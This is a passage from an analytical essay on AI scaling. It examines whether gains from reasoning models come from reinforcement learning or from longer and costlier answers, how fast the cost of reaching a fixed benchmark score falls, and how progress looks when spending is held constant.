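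OpenAI's presenters did not say what kind of training compute the o3 chart measures. Epoch AI concludes that it is almost certainly reinforcement learning compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart already scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if that were all the compute used to train it.

Neither chart shows how long the answers were at each stage of training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily during training. If o1's did too, some of the gain on the training chart also came from longer answers, and with answer length held fixed, training improved accuracy less than the slope implies.

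Comparisons between released models do hold the number of tokens fixed. Ord finds that o3 reached the same scores as o1 with about a third of the tokens. o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning, so this fits the square-root rule. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench. This second comparison supports the rule only weakly, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received. Ord suggests another tenfold increase because the rule would predict it.

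Both comparisons still help measure progress at fixed spending. Where scores rise 30 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, reaching the same score with a third of the tokens is equivalent to scoring 14 points higher at the same length. That is more than the 4 to 9 points Claude gained in its first step to reasoning. Later models therefore improved considerably without longer answers, although better pre-training and other changes may have produced part of this.

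### When the training stops being cheap

Poor returns from reinforcement learning mattered little at first because it used such a small share of training compute. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute takes total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. The developer uses 9% more training compute and gets a gain that would otherwise require tripling the compute for every answer. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that its developer, xAI, had already reached that point.

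The starting point of 1% is a guess, and published estimates vary widely. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning at about 20% of the compute used to pre-train its base model. The figure is under 1% for NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. These two models were first trained on reasoning written by other models, so they needed less reinforcement learning. A developer that starts at 20% reaches the expensive stage before its reinforcement learning compute has grown tenfold.

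Ord also compares reinforcement learning with the hundredfold increases in pre-training between successive GPT models up to GPT-4. By the older exchange rates, 100 times the training compute gives about the same gain as 1,000 times the inference compute. The square-root rule then implies that matching this gain would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. This combines two rough estimates from different tasks, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

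Ord's forecasts have softened somewhat. In his October 2025 essay, he expected perhaps one more jump from a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and in the revised version he allowed for "another jump or two" from a factor of 10 or 100. In February 2026, he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that he expected only a little slowing in 2026 and an appreciable amount from 2027. Rapid progress during 2026 is therefore consistent with that forecast.

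### Objections to the 10,000-to-100 comparison

Denain accepts much of this in a reply for Epoch AI, also from February 2026. Denain agrees that adding inference is often more efficient than adding reinforcement learning when a model can already solve a task with enough inference, and that training makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs. The returns to inference may even be better than Ord's figures imply, because they mostly leave out methods such as sampling many answers and choosing the best.

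The disagreement is over the slope for reinforcement learning. Denain notes that it comes from a few points on charts without numbered axes, and that such slopes often depend on details outsiders can't see. Ord gives relative values in his revised version, which resolves the complaint about the axes but not the other two.

Denain's stronger argument is that better methods can change the slope. One study of reinforcement learning scaling compared a newer method, Scaled RL, with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. Denain says Scaled RL's performance rose more than twice as steeply with the logarithm of compute on comparable benchmarks. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in compute needed for a given gain, so a 10,000-fold increase would become a 100-fold increase, the same as for inference. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it doesn't establish that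 leading developers have achieved a steeper slope. Still, its result means Ord's ratio may describe OpenAI's early methods better than it describes reinforcement learning in general.

The slope may also get steeper with more pre-training, as it did in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments. A ratio from o1 and o3 would then be too pessimistic for their successors. Developers still seem to expect logarithmic returns. Microsoft AI (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning system designed for "sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps. A steeper logarithmic line still requires ever larger increases in compute for each equal gain, but those increases become unaffordable later.

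A commenter named Peter, replying to Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a gain that first appears only in long answers can later appear in short ones. A developer can have a model produce long reasoning, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model on them. The next model may then reach the same answers with less reasoning, so the extra inference is used only once, for training. Peter also argues that comparisons of public models can't support a general law, because the base model, the later training and the test settings all change at once. That is a fair criticism of comparing o3 with GPT-5, but it applies less to the o1 training chart, which follows a single model.

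Denain also argues that the extra cost per answer is less persistent than Ord suggests, because the price of reaching a given score falls quickly.

### Scores with no written reasoning

Another way to remove the effect of longer answers is to prevent the model from writing any reasoning at all. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested this on 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems, mostly from contests for middle-school students. The models had to give a number immediately, after seeing ten examples of the format. In a second condition, the prompt contained the problem five times before the model answered:

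| Model | Problem given once | Problem given five times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 21.2% | 25.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.3% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1% | 53.7% |

The scores of the two Claude models in Ord's comparison differ by only 2 points, or about 19 problems. This supports his finding that most of the improvement in 3.7 Sonnet depended on the text it generated. It also makes it less likely that Anthropic started from a much stronger base model, since such a model would probably have scored higher in this comparison.

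The same pattern holds for OpenAI's models over a longer period. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, the company released o1, o3 and GPT-5, and scores on hard mathematics rose greatly when models could reason in writing. When they had to answer without it, the score rose by less than 2 points, and GPT-5.1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model that scored 28.2%. Reasoning training evidently does little to improve answers that a model has to give immediately.

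However, some models did improve a great deal without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 scored more than twice as high as Claude 3 Opus, which got 19.2%. With 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved about twice as many problems as it did without, reaching 90.6%.

Having a model read the problem five times adds computation without adding written reasoning, as does adding filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. Filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 45.2% to 51.0%. When Greenblatt told the model to expect filler but left it out, the score was 45.8%, so the gain came from the extra tokens, not the instruction. GPT-4o gained nothing from either method. Newer models can therefore make some use of extra computation even when the tokens contain no reasoning, but the effect is small compared with the 45 points that Opus 4.5 gained from written reasoning.

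The test has weaknesses. Greenblatt thinks most of the problems probably appear somewhere in the models' training data, although usually without the answer beside them. The problems also involve a lot of arithmetic, so the scores may be weak evidence about other kinds of thinking.

Denain notes that the ability to reason without writing seems to be growing exponentially. A percentage score can't grow exponentially for long, so Greenblatt instead measures how long the problems a model can solve would take a strong high-school competitor. He had Opus 4.5 estimate this time for each problem, then fitted the time at which a model's success rate falls to half. Repeating the problem makes this threshold about 1.3 times as long for the models that benefit. Because the times are a language model's guesses, the measure is better for comparing models than for judging their absolute ability.

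Denain adds that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be driving the growth, which may require larger models. Later evidence also points to pre-training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reasoning without a chain of thought improves with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly a base model predicts text). *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence from several sources of the same relation between perplexity and reasoning without a chain of thought.

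Better pre-training can therefore shorten a reasoning model's answers. If a model can do a step internally that its predecessor had to write out, it reaches the same result with fewer tokens. Some of the threefold savings from o1 to o3 and from o3 to GPT-5 may have come from better pre-training, in which case the return to reinforcement learning at a fixed length is even lower than Ord's rule suggests.

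## How fast the cost of a fixed score falls

A reasoning model's long answers are expensive when it is released but may become cheaper. Several studies track the lowest price at which any model reaches a fixed score. Their estimates of the yearly fall range from threefold to 900-fold, depending mainly on how they define the price and which scores they track.

### Price per token

In March 2025 Epoch AI took leading models' scores on six benchmarks over three years and tracked the price per million tokens of the cheapest model that matched each score. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 40 a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, while Microsoft's small model Phi 4 cost 12 cents in December 2024 and scored 53%.

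The top of the range is based on little data. At GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI's fitted price fell 53-fold, but over only seven months and four models. The annual rate of about 870-fold assumes that the same pace continues for five more months. Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls were also the most recent and may not persist.

Price per token tracks the cost of an answer only if answers stay about the same length. If a new model charges a tenth as much per token but writes 20 times as many tokens, its answers cost twice as much. Denain acknowledges in a later article for Epoch AI that the March 2025 study does not account for reasoning models.

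The error can also run the other way, as in Denain's own example. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed only about 5 million. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was almost three times as expensive. A chart of token prices would therefore show a rise, even though the score had become cheaper to reach. At that rate, the cost would fall about fivefold in a full year.

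### The price of a whole benchmark

Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying each model's token counts by its token prices. They took the counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs and the cheapest seller's prices from Internet Archive copies of Artificial Analysis's website. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. If a seller changed its price, the model gets a new data point, so GPQA Diamond has 138 points from 93 models. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, has only 21 points from 19 models.

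They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂ t

Here t is time in years and logit(score) is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The coefficient β₂ measures how the price changes each year among models with the same score. With natural logarithms, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year, so a β₂ of −1.67 means a 5.3-fold yearly fall.

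The main estimates use only models on the Pareto frontier, leaving out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price:

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, frontier models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

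A factor below 1 means the price rose, so the SWE-bench data are consistent with no fall in price. That estimate uses only 13 frontier points.

Gundlach and colleagues' threefold yearly gain from algorithms comes from the trend in open models, after dividing out the fall in hardware costs. Anyone with the hardware can run an open model, which should keep its price close to the cost of running it, so they attribute the faster overall fall to competition. Their tables imply these yearly factors, which multiply to the total:

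| Cause | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

"Algorithms" here covers every non-hardware technical improvement, including better training data and smaller models. The hardware factor is based on costs falling 30% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now puts the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar at 49%, and using that figure would lower the algorithmic factors only to about 3.1.

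The competition factor is much less certain. The interval for open models on the mock AIME is 1.9 to 11.3, so the difference from the overall trend could all be noise. The algorithmic estimate also depends on the choice of frontier models. Among all open models, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the assumed fall in hardware costs.

The cost of a fixed score can fall even as the cost of a new record rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because each record is a higher score. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which inference prices fall tenfold, but scoring one percentage point higher takes 100 times as much inference. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one did.

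### The cost of a right answer

A benchmark's price covers the wrong answers as well as the right ones. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, instead measure the expected cost of getting one right answer to a given problem:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / success rate

Cost-of-pass is the average cost of getting one right answer, calculated as the price of one attempt divided by the success rate. A model that succeeds on a fifth of its attempts needs five on average, so its cost-of-pass is five times the price of one attempt. Suppose a direct answer costs 1 cent and is right 5% of the time, while a reasoned answer costs 10 cents and is right 80% of the time. The cost-of-pass is then 20 cents for the direct method and 12.5 cents for the reasoned one. On an easier problem, with success rates of 90% and 99%, it is 1.1 cents for the direct method and 10.1 cents for the reasoned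 one. The formula assumes attempts are independent and leaves out the cost of recognising a right answer.

Erol and colleagues applied the measure to ten models released between May 2024 and February 2025. Because a model that never solves a problem has an infinite cost-of-pass, they let a human expert, whom they assume to be always right, take over wherever the expert is cheaper. Averaged over each test, the cost per problem with one model and the expert available was:

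| Model | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $0.17 | $14.07 | $0.96 | $14.01 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $0.14 | $10.43 | $1.13 | $8.67 |
| o1 | $0.22 | $8.07 | $0.90 | $2.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.17 | $14.57 | $0.21 | $3.41 |
| o3-mini | $0.11 | $8.18 | $0.76 | $2.03 |

The expert's fee, which appears to be $20 per problem, seems to make up most of the AIME column. If GPT-4o never solved 21 of the 30 problems, the expert's share of its average cost would be $14.00, one cent less than the reported figure. Similarly, if o3-mini failed to solve three problems, the fee would account for $2.00 of its $2.03. The reasoning models therefore lowered the cost on the AIME mainly by solving problems that GPT-4o never solved, which is a gain in reach more than in efficiency.

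Compared with using only non-reasoning models, including reasoning models lowered the best available cost of a right answer by 81% on the AIME, 74% on MATH-500 and 50% on GPQA Diamond. Without them, a right answer to an AIME problem would have cost about five times as much. They did not lower the cost on two-digit addition or a test of social bias. Taking a majority vote of three or four answers from the non-reasoning models did not lower the cost on any test. A vote of three triples the cost, so it would have to triple the success rate to break even.

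Over the nine months, the lowest available cost halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on the AIME. Gundlach and colleagues convert these rates to annual declines of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold. However, the fitted curve levels off at a minimum cost, and the halving times apply only to the cost above that minimum.

### Estimates from 2026

The longest record is in Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a report for Epoch AI. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and finds that the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

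The cost of reaching some scores fell much faster than this average. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, track the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025 it was about 30 cents a question with a model they call o3, although the date they give is that of the smaller o3-mini. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for about 0.04 cents a question. They put the fall at 725-fold, which is about 85-fold a year.

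Roodman also finds that a score's price falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. According to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), the price falls 66% a quarter at first, or about 75-fold a year, and more slowly after about two years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

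Ruiloba Portilla estimated the cost of running Artificial Analysis's index of benchmarks by multiplying each model's output tokens by their price. For several index scores, he tracked the cheapest model to reach each one. The median fall in cost was 73-fold a year, but an average weighted by each trend's statistical precision was 32,000-fold. Nearly all of the difference came from the trend for a score of 20, which o1's high price and long answers made extremely steep. Without that trend, the weighted average was 27-fold. A line through a few points can fit almost perfectly by chance, so weighting by apparent precision can let one unusual trend dominate the average.

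The estimated rate of decline can depend as much on the fitting method as on the data. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* tracks the cheapest model at each level of accuracy on two programming benchmarks. On Aider Polyglot, one of the two, the cost halves every 2.4 months (a yearly fall of about 30-fold) if the fit attributes all the scatter to costs, every 1.4 months (about 370-fold) if it divides the scatter between costs and dates, and every month (about 3,200-fold) if it attributes all the scatter to dates.

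### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Tokens, at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run, with scores pooled | 5- to 12-fold |
| Erol and colleagues | A right answer | 3-fold (AIME), 25-fold (MATH-500) |
| Denain | One FrontierMath score | about 5-fold |
| Ruiloba Portilla | A run of the index, at fixed levels | 73-fold (median) |
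| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a score | 13-fold |

Estimates based on token prices generally show faster declines. In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, Scher finds that the price per token at a given level of the Artificial Analysis index falls 37-fold a year at the median, or 82-fold with his own weights. But he considers the cost of running a benchmark a better measure, and for that he defers to Gundlach and colleagues.

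Counting tokens can't be the whole explanation, since Ruiloba Portilla also priced complete runs and still found a 73-fold fall. His method starts each trend with the first model to reach a level. That model is often expensive because its developer was trying to set a record, which makes the later fall steeper. The o3 preview's larger run had the same effect on ARC-AGI. Gundlach and colleagues instead estimate one trend across all scores, including older ones whose prices had already stopped falling quickly.

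No single rate therefore applies to every score. For the cost of running a whole benchmark, a 5- to 13-fold fall per year is a reasonable average, and a fall of several tens of times is plausible in the first year after a record score. The estimates in the hundreds come from token prices, very short periods or sensitive fits, and are a poor guide to the next few years.

### What makes a score cheaper

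Denain points first to smaller models, which need less computation per token and which developers can distil from a leading model's reasoning. Ruiloba Portilla also finds that models in general shrink by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make best use of their training compute.

Newer models also need fewer tokens. Besides the FrontierMath case, Denain notes that Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning much less wordy than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

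Sellers have found cheaper ways to run a model of a given size. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them together, which takes less time than writing them one by one. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity therefore handled about 1.8 times as much work, although some of this gain may come from chips with faster memory.

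Cheaper chips account for only a small part of the fall. Multiplying the 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar by the factor of 1.8 gives about 2.6. If the total is 13-fold, another factor of about 5 must come from smaller models, shorter reasoning and lower profit margins. This division is rough because the figures cover different periods, but it suggests most of the fall comes from changes in the models and in sellers' margins.

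### Tuning and profit margins

As with ARC-AGI, the price of a benchmark score may fall faster than the price of useful work. Denain warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Models below a certain size also probably can't have strong general abilities, however well developers train them. A commenter on Scher's post says that developers tune newer models more heavily to benchmarks, and that test questions increasingly leak into training data. Scher accepts both as important limitations.

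Nobody has measured how much of the fall this explains. SWE-bench Verified is the benchmark closest to ordinary paid work, but it has too little data to establish any fall. The FrontierMath result is somewhat reassuring because GPT-5.2 is a leading general model, so distillation into a small, brittle model can't explain its lower cost.

Thinner profit margins may also explain some of the fall. Gundlach and colleagues found a sudden price drop among models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, with no matching drop among open models, and suspect that competition caused it. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* explains that competition stops lowering prices once they approach the seller's costs, while technical progress can continue. The threefold yearly gain from algorithms is therefore a safer basis for a long forecast than the full 5- to 12-fold fall.

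### When the first result is expensive

If a model sets a record at c times the usual cost, and the price of that score then falls by a factor of f each year, the score reaches the usual cost after

log c / log f years

For o1, c was about 25 relative to GPT-4o. At Gundlach and colleagues' rate for GPQA Diamond, o1's scores would be available at GPT-4o's price after 23 months. At Roodman's average rate, it would take 15 months, and at the faster rate for new records, 9 months. On a chart of record scores, o1's result therefore appears roughly one to two years earlier than it would on a chart that held spending at GPT-4o's level, which explains part of the apparent jump.

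This argument would be circular if prices had begun to fall quickly only because of reasoning models, but they were already falling quickly without them. Epoch AI's 40-fold yearly fall in the price of matching GPT-4's GPQA score came from non-reasoning models, although Erol and colleagues credit reasoning models with most of the saving on hard mathematics. Epoch AI's rate is based on the price per token, but this should distort it only modestly because the models compared answered fairly briefly.

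A fast fall in the cost of a score can't show how large the initial gain was if no earlier model could reach that score at any price. The AIME results suggest that many problems were beyond GPT-4o at any price, so the later fall in price doesn't reduce o1's gain in the range of problems it could solve.

As record costs rise, each new record also takes longer to become available at a fixed budget. Suppose this year's record costs $1 a question, each year's record costs ten times as much as the last, and the price of any given score falls tenfold a year. Next year's record will cost $10 and take one more year to fall to $1. The following year's will cost $100 and take two. Someone who always spends $1 a question will therefore get next year's record in two years and the following year's in four, so they will see progress at half the speed of the records. The measured ranges, a 3- to 18-fold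 annual rise for records and a 5- to 12-fold annual fall for fixed scores, both include the tenfold rate used in this example.

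## Progress over time with spending held constant

Falling prices show how long a buyer must wait for a record score to become cheap. For a buyer with a fixed budget, how fast the best affordable score rises matters more. To measure this, Gundlach and colleagues used their benchmark prices to fit the trend in scores twice, first ignoring the cost of each run and then holding it constant.

### The trend with and without cost

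They again use the logit of the score, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer, which is 0 at 50%, 1 at 73% and 2 at 88%. The two equations are:

logit(score) = α + β t

logit(score) = α′ + β′ t + γ log₁₀(price)

Here t is time in years and the price is the cost of running the whole benchmark once. The paper doesn't give the base of the price logarithm, but its tables are consistent only if the base is 10. The coefficient β is the yearly rise in the logit regardless of what the models cost, and β′ is the yearly rise among models that cost the same. β′ would be close to zero if scores had improved only because runs became more expensive, and would equal β if spending had contributed nothing.

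For models on the Pareto frontier, the results were:

| Benchmark | Data points | Yearly rise (β) | Yearly rise at constant cost (β′) | Share that goes with higher spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |

A year of progress raises a GPQA Diamond score of 50% to 79% on the first trend and to 66% at constant cost. About half of the GPQA trend is therefore associated with higher spending, compared with only about a sixth to a fifth of the other two. The SWE-bench estimate of 1.10 has a standard error of 0.57, which is too large to distinguish a share of a fifth from zero.

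### Why GPQA Diamond stands out

In regressions of this kind, the difference between the two time coefficients has a simple form:

β − β′ = γ × (yearly rise in log₁₀ of the price)

The share depends on how much a tenfold increase in spending helps and on how fast spending grew. The published coefficients make it possible to separate the two:

| Benchmark | γ | Effect of ten times the price on the odds of a right answer | Implied growth in price per year |
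|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.57 | 1.8 times | about 12-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 1.5 | 4.5 times | about 2-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.73 | 2.1 times | about 2-fold |

Higher spending goes with the largest gains on the mock AIME, but it explains the smallest share of progress there. It explains the largest share on GPQA Diamond because the cost of a run grew much faster among that benchmark's frontier models. If the cost of a mock AIME run had also grown 12-fold a year, with the other coefficients unchanged, spending would have accounted for about 43% of the mock AIME trend.

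Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the mathematics and software benchmarks gained more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run. The mock AIME's rise of 2.2 at constant cost, three times GPQA Diamond's, fits this explanation. But the 15% is not evidence that long answers matter little in mathematics.

### Models that set records

The regression result for GPQA Diamond is different when only models that set a new record are included. The time coefficient is 1.00 with and without the control for cost, which would mean that none of the progress in records was associated with higher spending.

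Taken literally, this is a serious problem for the finding of one half. The standard error at constant cost is only 0.10, so a fall to 0.5 would be well outside the margin of error. But the sample has seven models and is poorly suited to measuring the effect of price. Only one model holds the record at a time, so the regression never compares a cheap model with an expensive one from the same month. The sample also leaves out expensive models that failed to set a record, and selecting models by score in this way can hide a real effect of spending.

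The mock AIME results show how unreliable such small samples are. With five record-setting models, controlling for cost raises the time coefficient from 2.5 to 3.3, and the spending coefficient γ is −1.5. That estimate implies that spending ten times as much cuts the odds of a right answer by a factor of 4.5, which contradicts nearly every experiment with thinking budgets. On SWE-bench Verified, also with five models, controlling for cost lowers the time coefficient from 1.00 to 0.77.

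The record-setting models therefore limit what the result for the wider frontier applies to, but they don't overturn it. The share of one half describes a frontier that includes many small, cheap models. Gundlach and colleagues also compare the trend in records with the constant-cost trend on that wider frontier. Records rose 48% faster on GPQA Diamond, 14% faster on the mock AIME and 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified. On GPQA Diamond, the difference between the two trends makes up about a third of the rise in records. With all 138 GPQA data points, including models off the frontier, the share is 39%. A fair summary for GPQA Diamond is that the share is between a third and a half.

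### Why this is not the effect of spending

These data are observational, so γ measures the association between scores and prices, which may differ from what a developer would gain by spending more. Expensive models are often larger and trained with more compute, and the regression attributes some of the benefit of that training to the price of a run. Sellers can also charge more for a model because it is better. Both effects would make longer answers look more important than they are.

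Controlling for cost can also remove too much of the measured progress. Like Ord's split of the Claude gain, the regression counts whatever a model gains from learning to use long answers as an effect of spending, even though an older model given the same money could not have achieved it. The equation also assumes that ten times the spending has the same effect on every model. If reasoning models make better use of a large budget, as Model C did in the earlier example, a single γ can't describe both them and their predecessors.

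A fixed price also buys more computation each year, because hardware gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its cost fell 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying the logarithm of that factor by γ attributes about 0.09 of the 0.68 on GPQA Diamond to cheaper hardware, and about 0.23 of the 2.2 on the mock AIME. Progress at a fixed number of operations was therefore somewhat slower than at a fixed price. Price cuts have a similar effect, because a model enters the data again when its price changes, and the same score at a lower price counts as progress. These repeated entries are not independent, so the true standard errors are probably larger than the published ones.

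The main difficulty in judging the trend is that the prices begin in April 2024, only five months before o1-preview. The regression also fits one average rate to the whole period up to November 2025. It is good evidence that scores kept rising at constant cost, but it can't show whether they rose faster or slower than before reasoning models.

### Progress under a spending cap

Gundlach and colleagues also use a simpler method that needs no regression. They set a maximum price for a run of the benchmark and plot the best score so far among models under that price. On GPQA Diamond, the curves for low caps level off while the curve without a cap keeps rising. On the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, the cap makes much less difference. At one point, a model that cost $0.10 to run on the mock AIME matched the score a $1.00 model had reached about three months earlier.

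That comparison is a poor guide to the general rate because it covers a single rapid fall, of the kind that often follows an expensive new score. A tenfold fall every three months would compound to 10,000-fold in a year, while the same researchers' regression gives 11.7-fold a year for this benchmark.

The levelling-off on GPQA Diamond may also have been temporary, since cheap models kept improving, or at least reached 75% at a much lower price. The median run among frontier models cost $0.08. By Roodman and Bye's figures, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75% in a run that also cost about $0.08 in mid-2026, while the same score cost roughly $59 in January 2025.

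*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares the best overall score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with the best score among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens. This limits the price per token, but an answer can still cost more if it uses more tokens.

### Scores at equal token counts

Ruiloba Portilla's half-year curves hold tokens constant instead of dollars, which removes the effect of changes in hardware prices and profit margins. He used Artificial Analysis's results on GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each half-year of releases, he sorted the runs by token use into eight bands, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

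Curves for later periods are higher, though within each period the gains still shrink as the number of tokens grows. The rise agrees with the constant-cost regressions, and it is better evidence that the models themselves improved, because falling prices don't affect comparisons at the same number of tokens.

Some of the rise may come from the averaging method. Ruiloba Portilla keeps any band with at least four runs. The average covers every run in a band of four, but only the best quarter in a band of 40. If evaluators tested more models in later periods, the average would rise even if the typical model had not improved.

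To see whether models were gaining more from each additional token, he fitted a line to each half-year:

score = a + b log₁₀(tokens)

He left out runs that used more tokens than the top-scoring run but scored lower, so b describes only the rising part of the curve. On the AIME, b fell steadily from one period to the next, which could reflect high scores, where any curve flattens. On the other benchmarks, b rose and fell with no clear trend, although he emphasizes the ones where it increased in his conclusion.

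On all four tests, b fell between the first and second halves of 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. If reasoning training had made the benefit of extra tokens much steeper, b would probably have risen. But Ruiloba Portilla has much less data for early 2024, so this is only weak evidence against a steeper curve. Scores also came to peak at higher token counts, with the long-document test as the main exception. This suggests instead that models became able to benefit from more tokens before their scores peaked, as McFadyen and colleagues found for individual models.

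### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known evidence of an acceleration comes from Epoch AI's capabilities index, which does not hold spending constant. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that each model m has a single capability C_m, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b:

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

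The function σ, the inverse of the logit, turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models that shared no benchmark. The equation has no term for tokens or cost, so it treats a gain from longer answers as a gain in capability.

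In practice, the index favors high inference compute. Epoch AI takes each model's best score on each benchmark across all settings, including thinking effort, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. That is sensible for an index of capability, but it means a model can gain points from a new maximum-effort setting without improving at the old settings.

The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the comparison between rates is informative. Epoch AI fitted the often-quoted rate of 14 points a year to record-setting reasoning models from September 2024, and the rate of 6 points a year to record-setting non-reasoning models from March 2023 to February 2025, so the two periods overlap. The two fitted lines were already 4.7 points apart on the day OpenAI released o1-preview, or about nine months of progress at the lower rate.

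In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set records on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit rises 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards, with 90% intervals of 6 to 11 and 13 to 18. It also scored better than a single straight line on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters, in about 90% of resampled datasets on one and 80% on the other.

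Reasoning models don't easily explain the estimated date of the break, because its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024 and so ends more than three weeks before o1-preview came out. The estimate may be too early because the fit forces the two lines to meet. If scores jumped in September 2024, a fit that allows no jump has to start the faster rise earlier. The 14-point line, extended backwards, meets the 6-point line in early February 2024, so a jump in September could produce an estimated break in the spring.

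But non-reasoning models also improved faster on the index during 2024. Their top score rose by only 0.3 points in the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus (February 2024), then by 9.3 points in the 11 months to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a rate of about 10 points a year. This rate is rough, because the uncertainty on each score is several points. Still, some of the acceleration seems to have happened without reasoning training, in models that gave fairly short answers.

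None of these tests for a break controls for cost. WeirdML V2, the set of programming tasks that showed no acceleration, comes closest in Epoch AI's work. It limits models to five attempts but doesn't fix how much they can write in each one. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

The regressions allow a rough guess at how fast the index would rise at constant cost. On any one benchmark, the logit of the score rises in proportion to capability, so a share of the trend in logits applies equally to the index. If records on the index outpaced the constant-cost trend by 48%, as on GPQA Diamond, the recent rate of 15.5 points a year would fall to about 10.4. With the mock AIME's 14%, it would fall to 13.6. Both are above the earlier rate of 8.3, which would also be lower if spending rose before 2024. Removing the 48% share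 from the Pareto frontier instead gives 8.1, and the acceleration disappears unless the earlier rate falls too.

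## What AI agents cost relative to people on longer tasks

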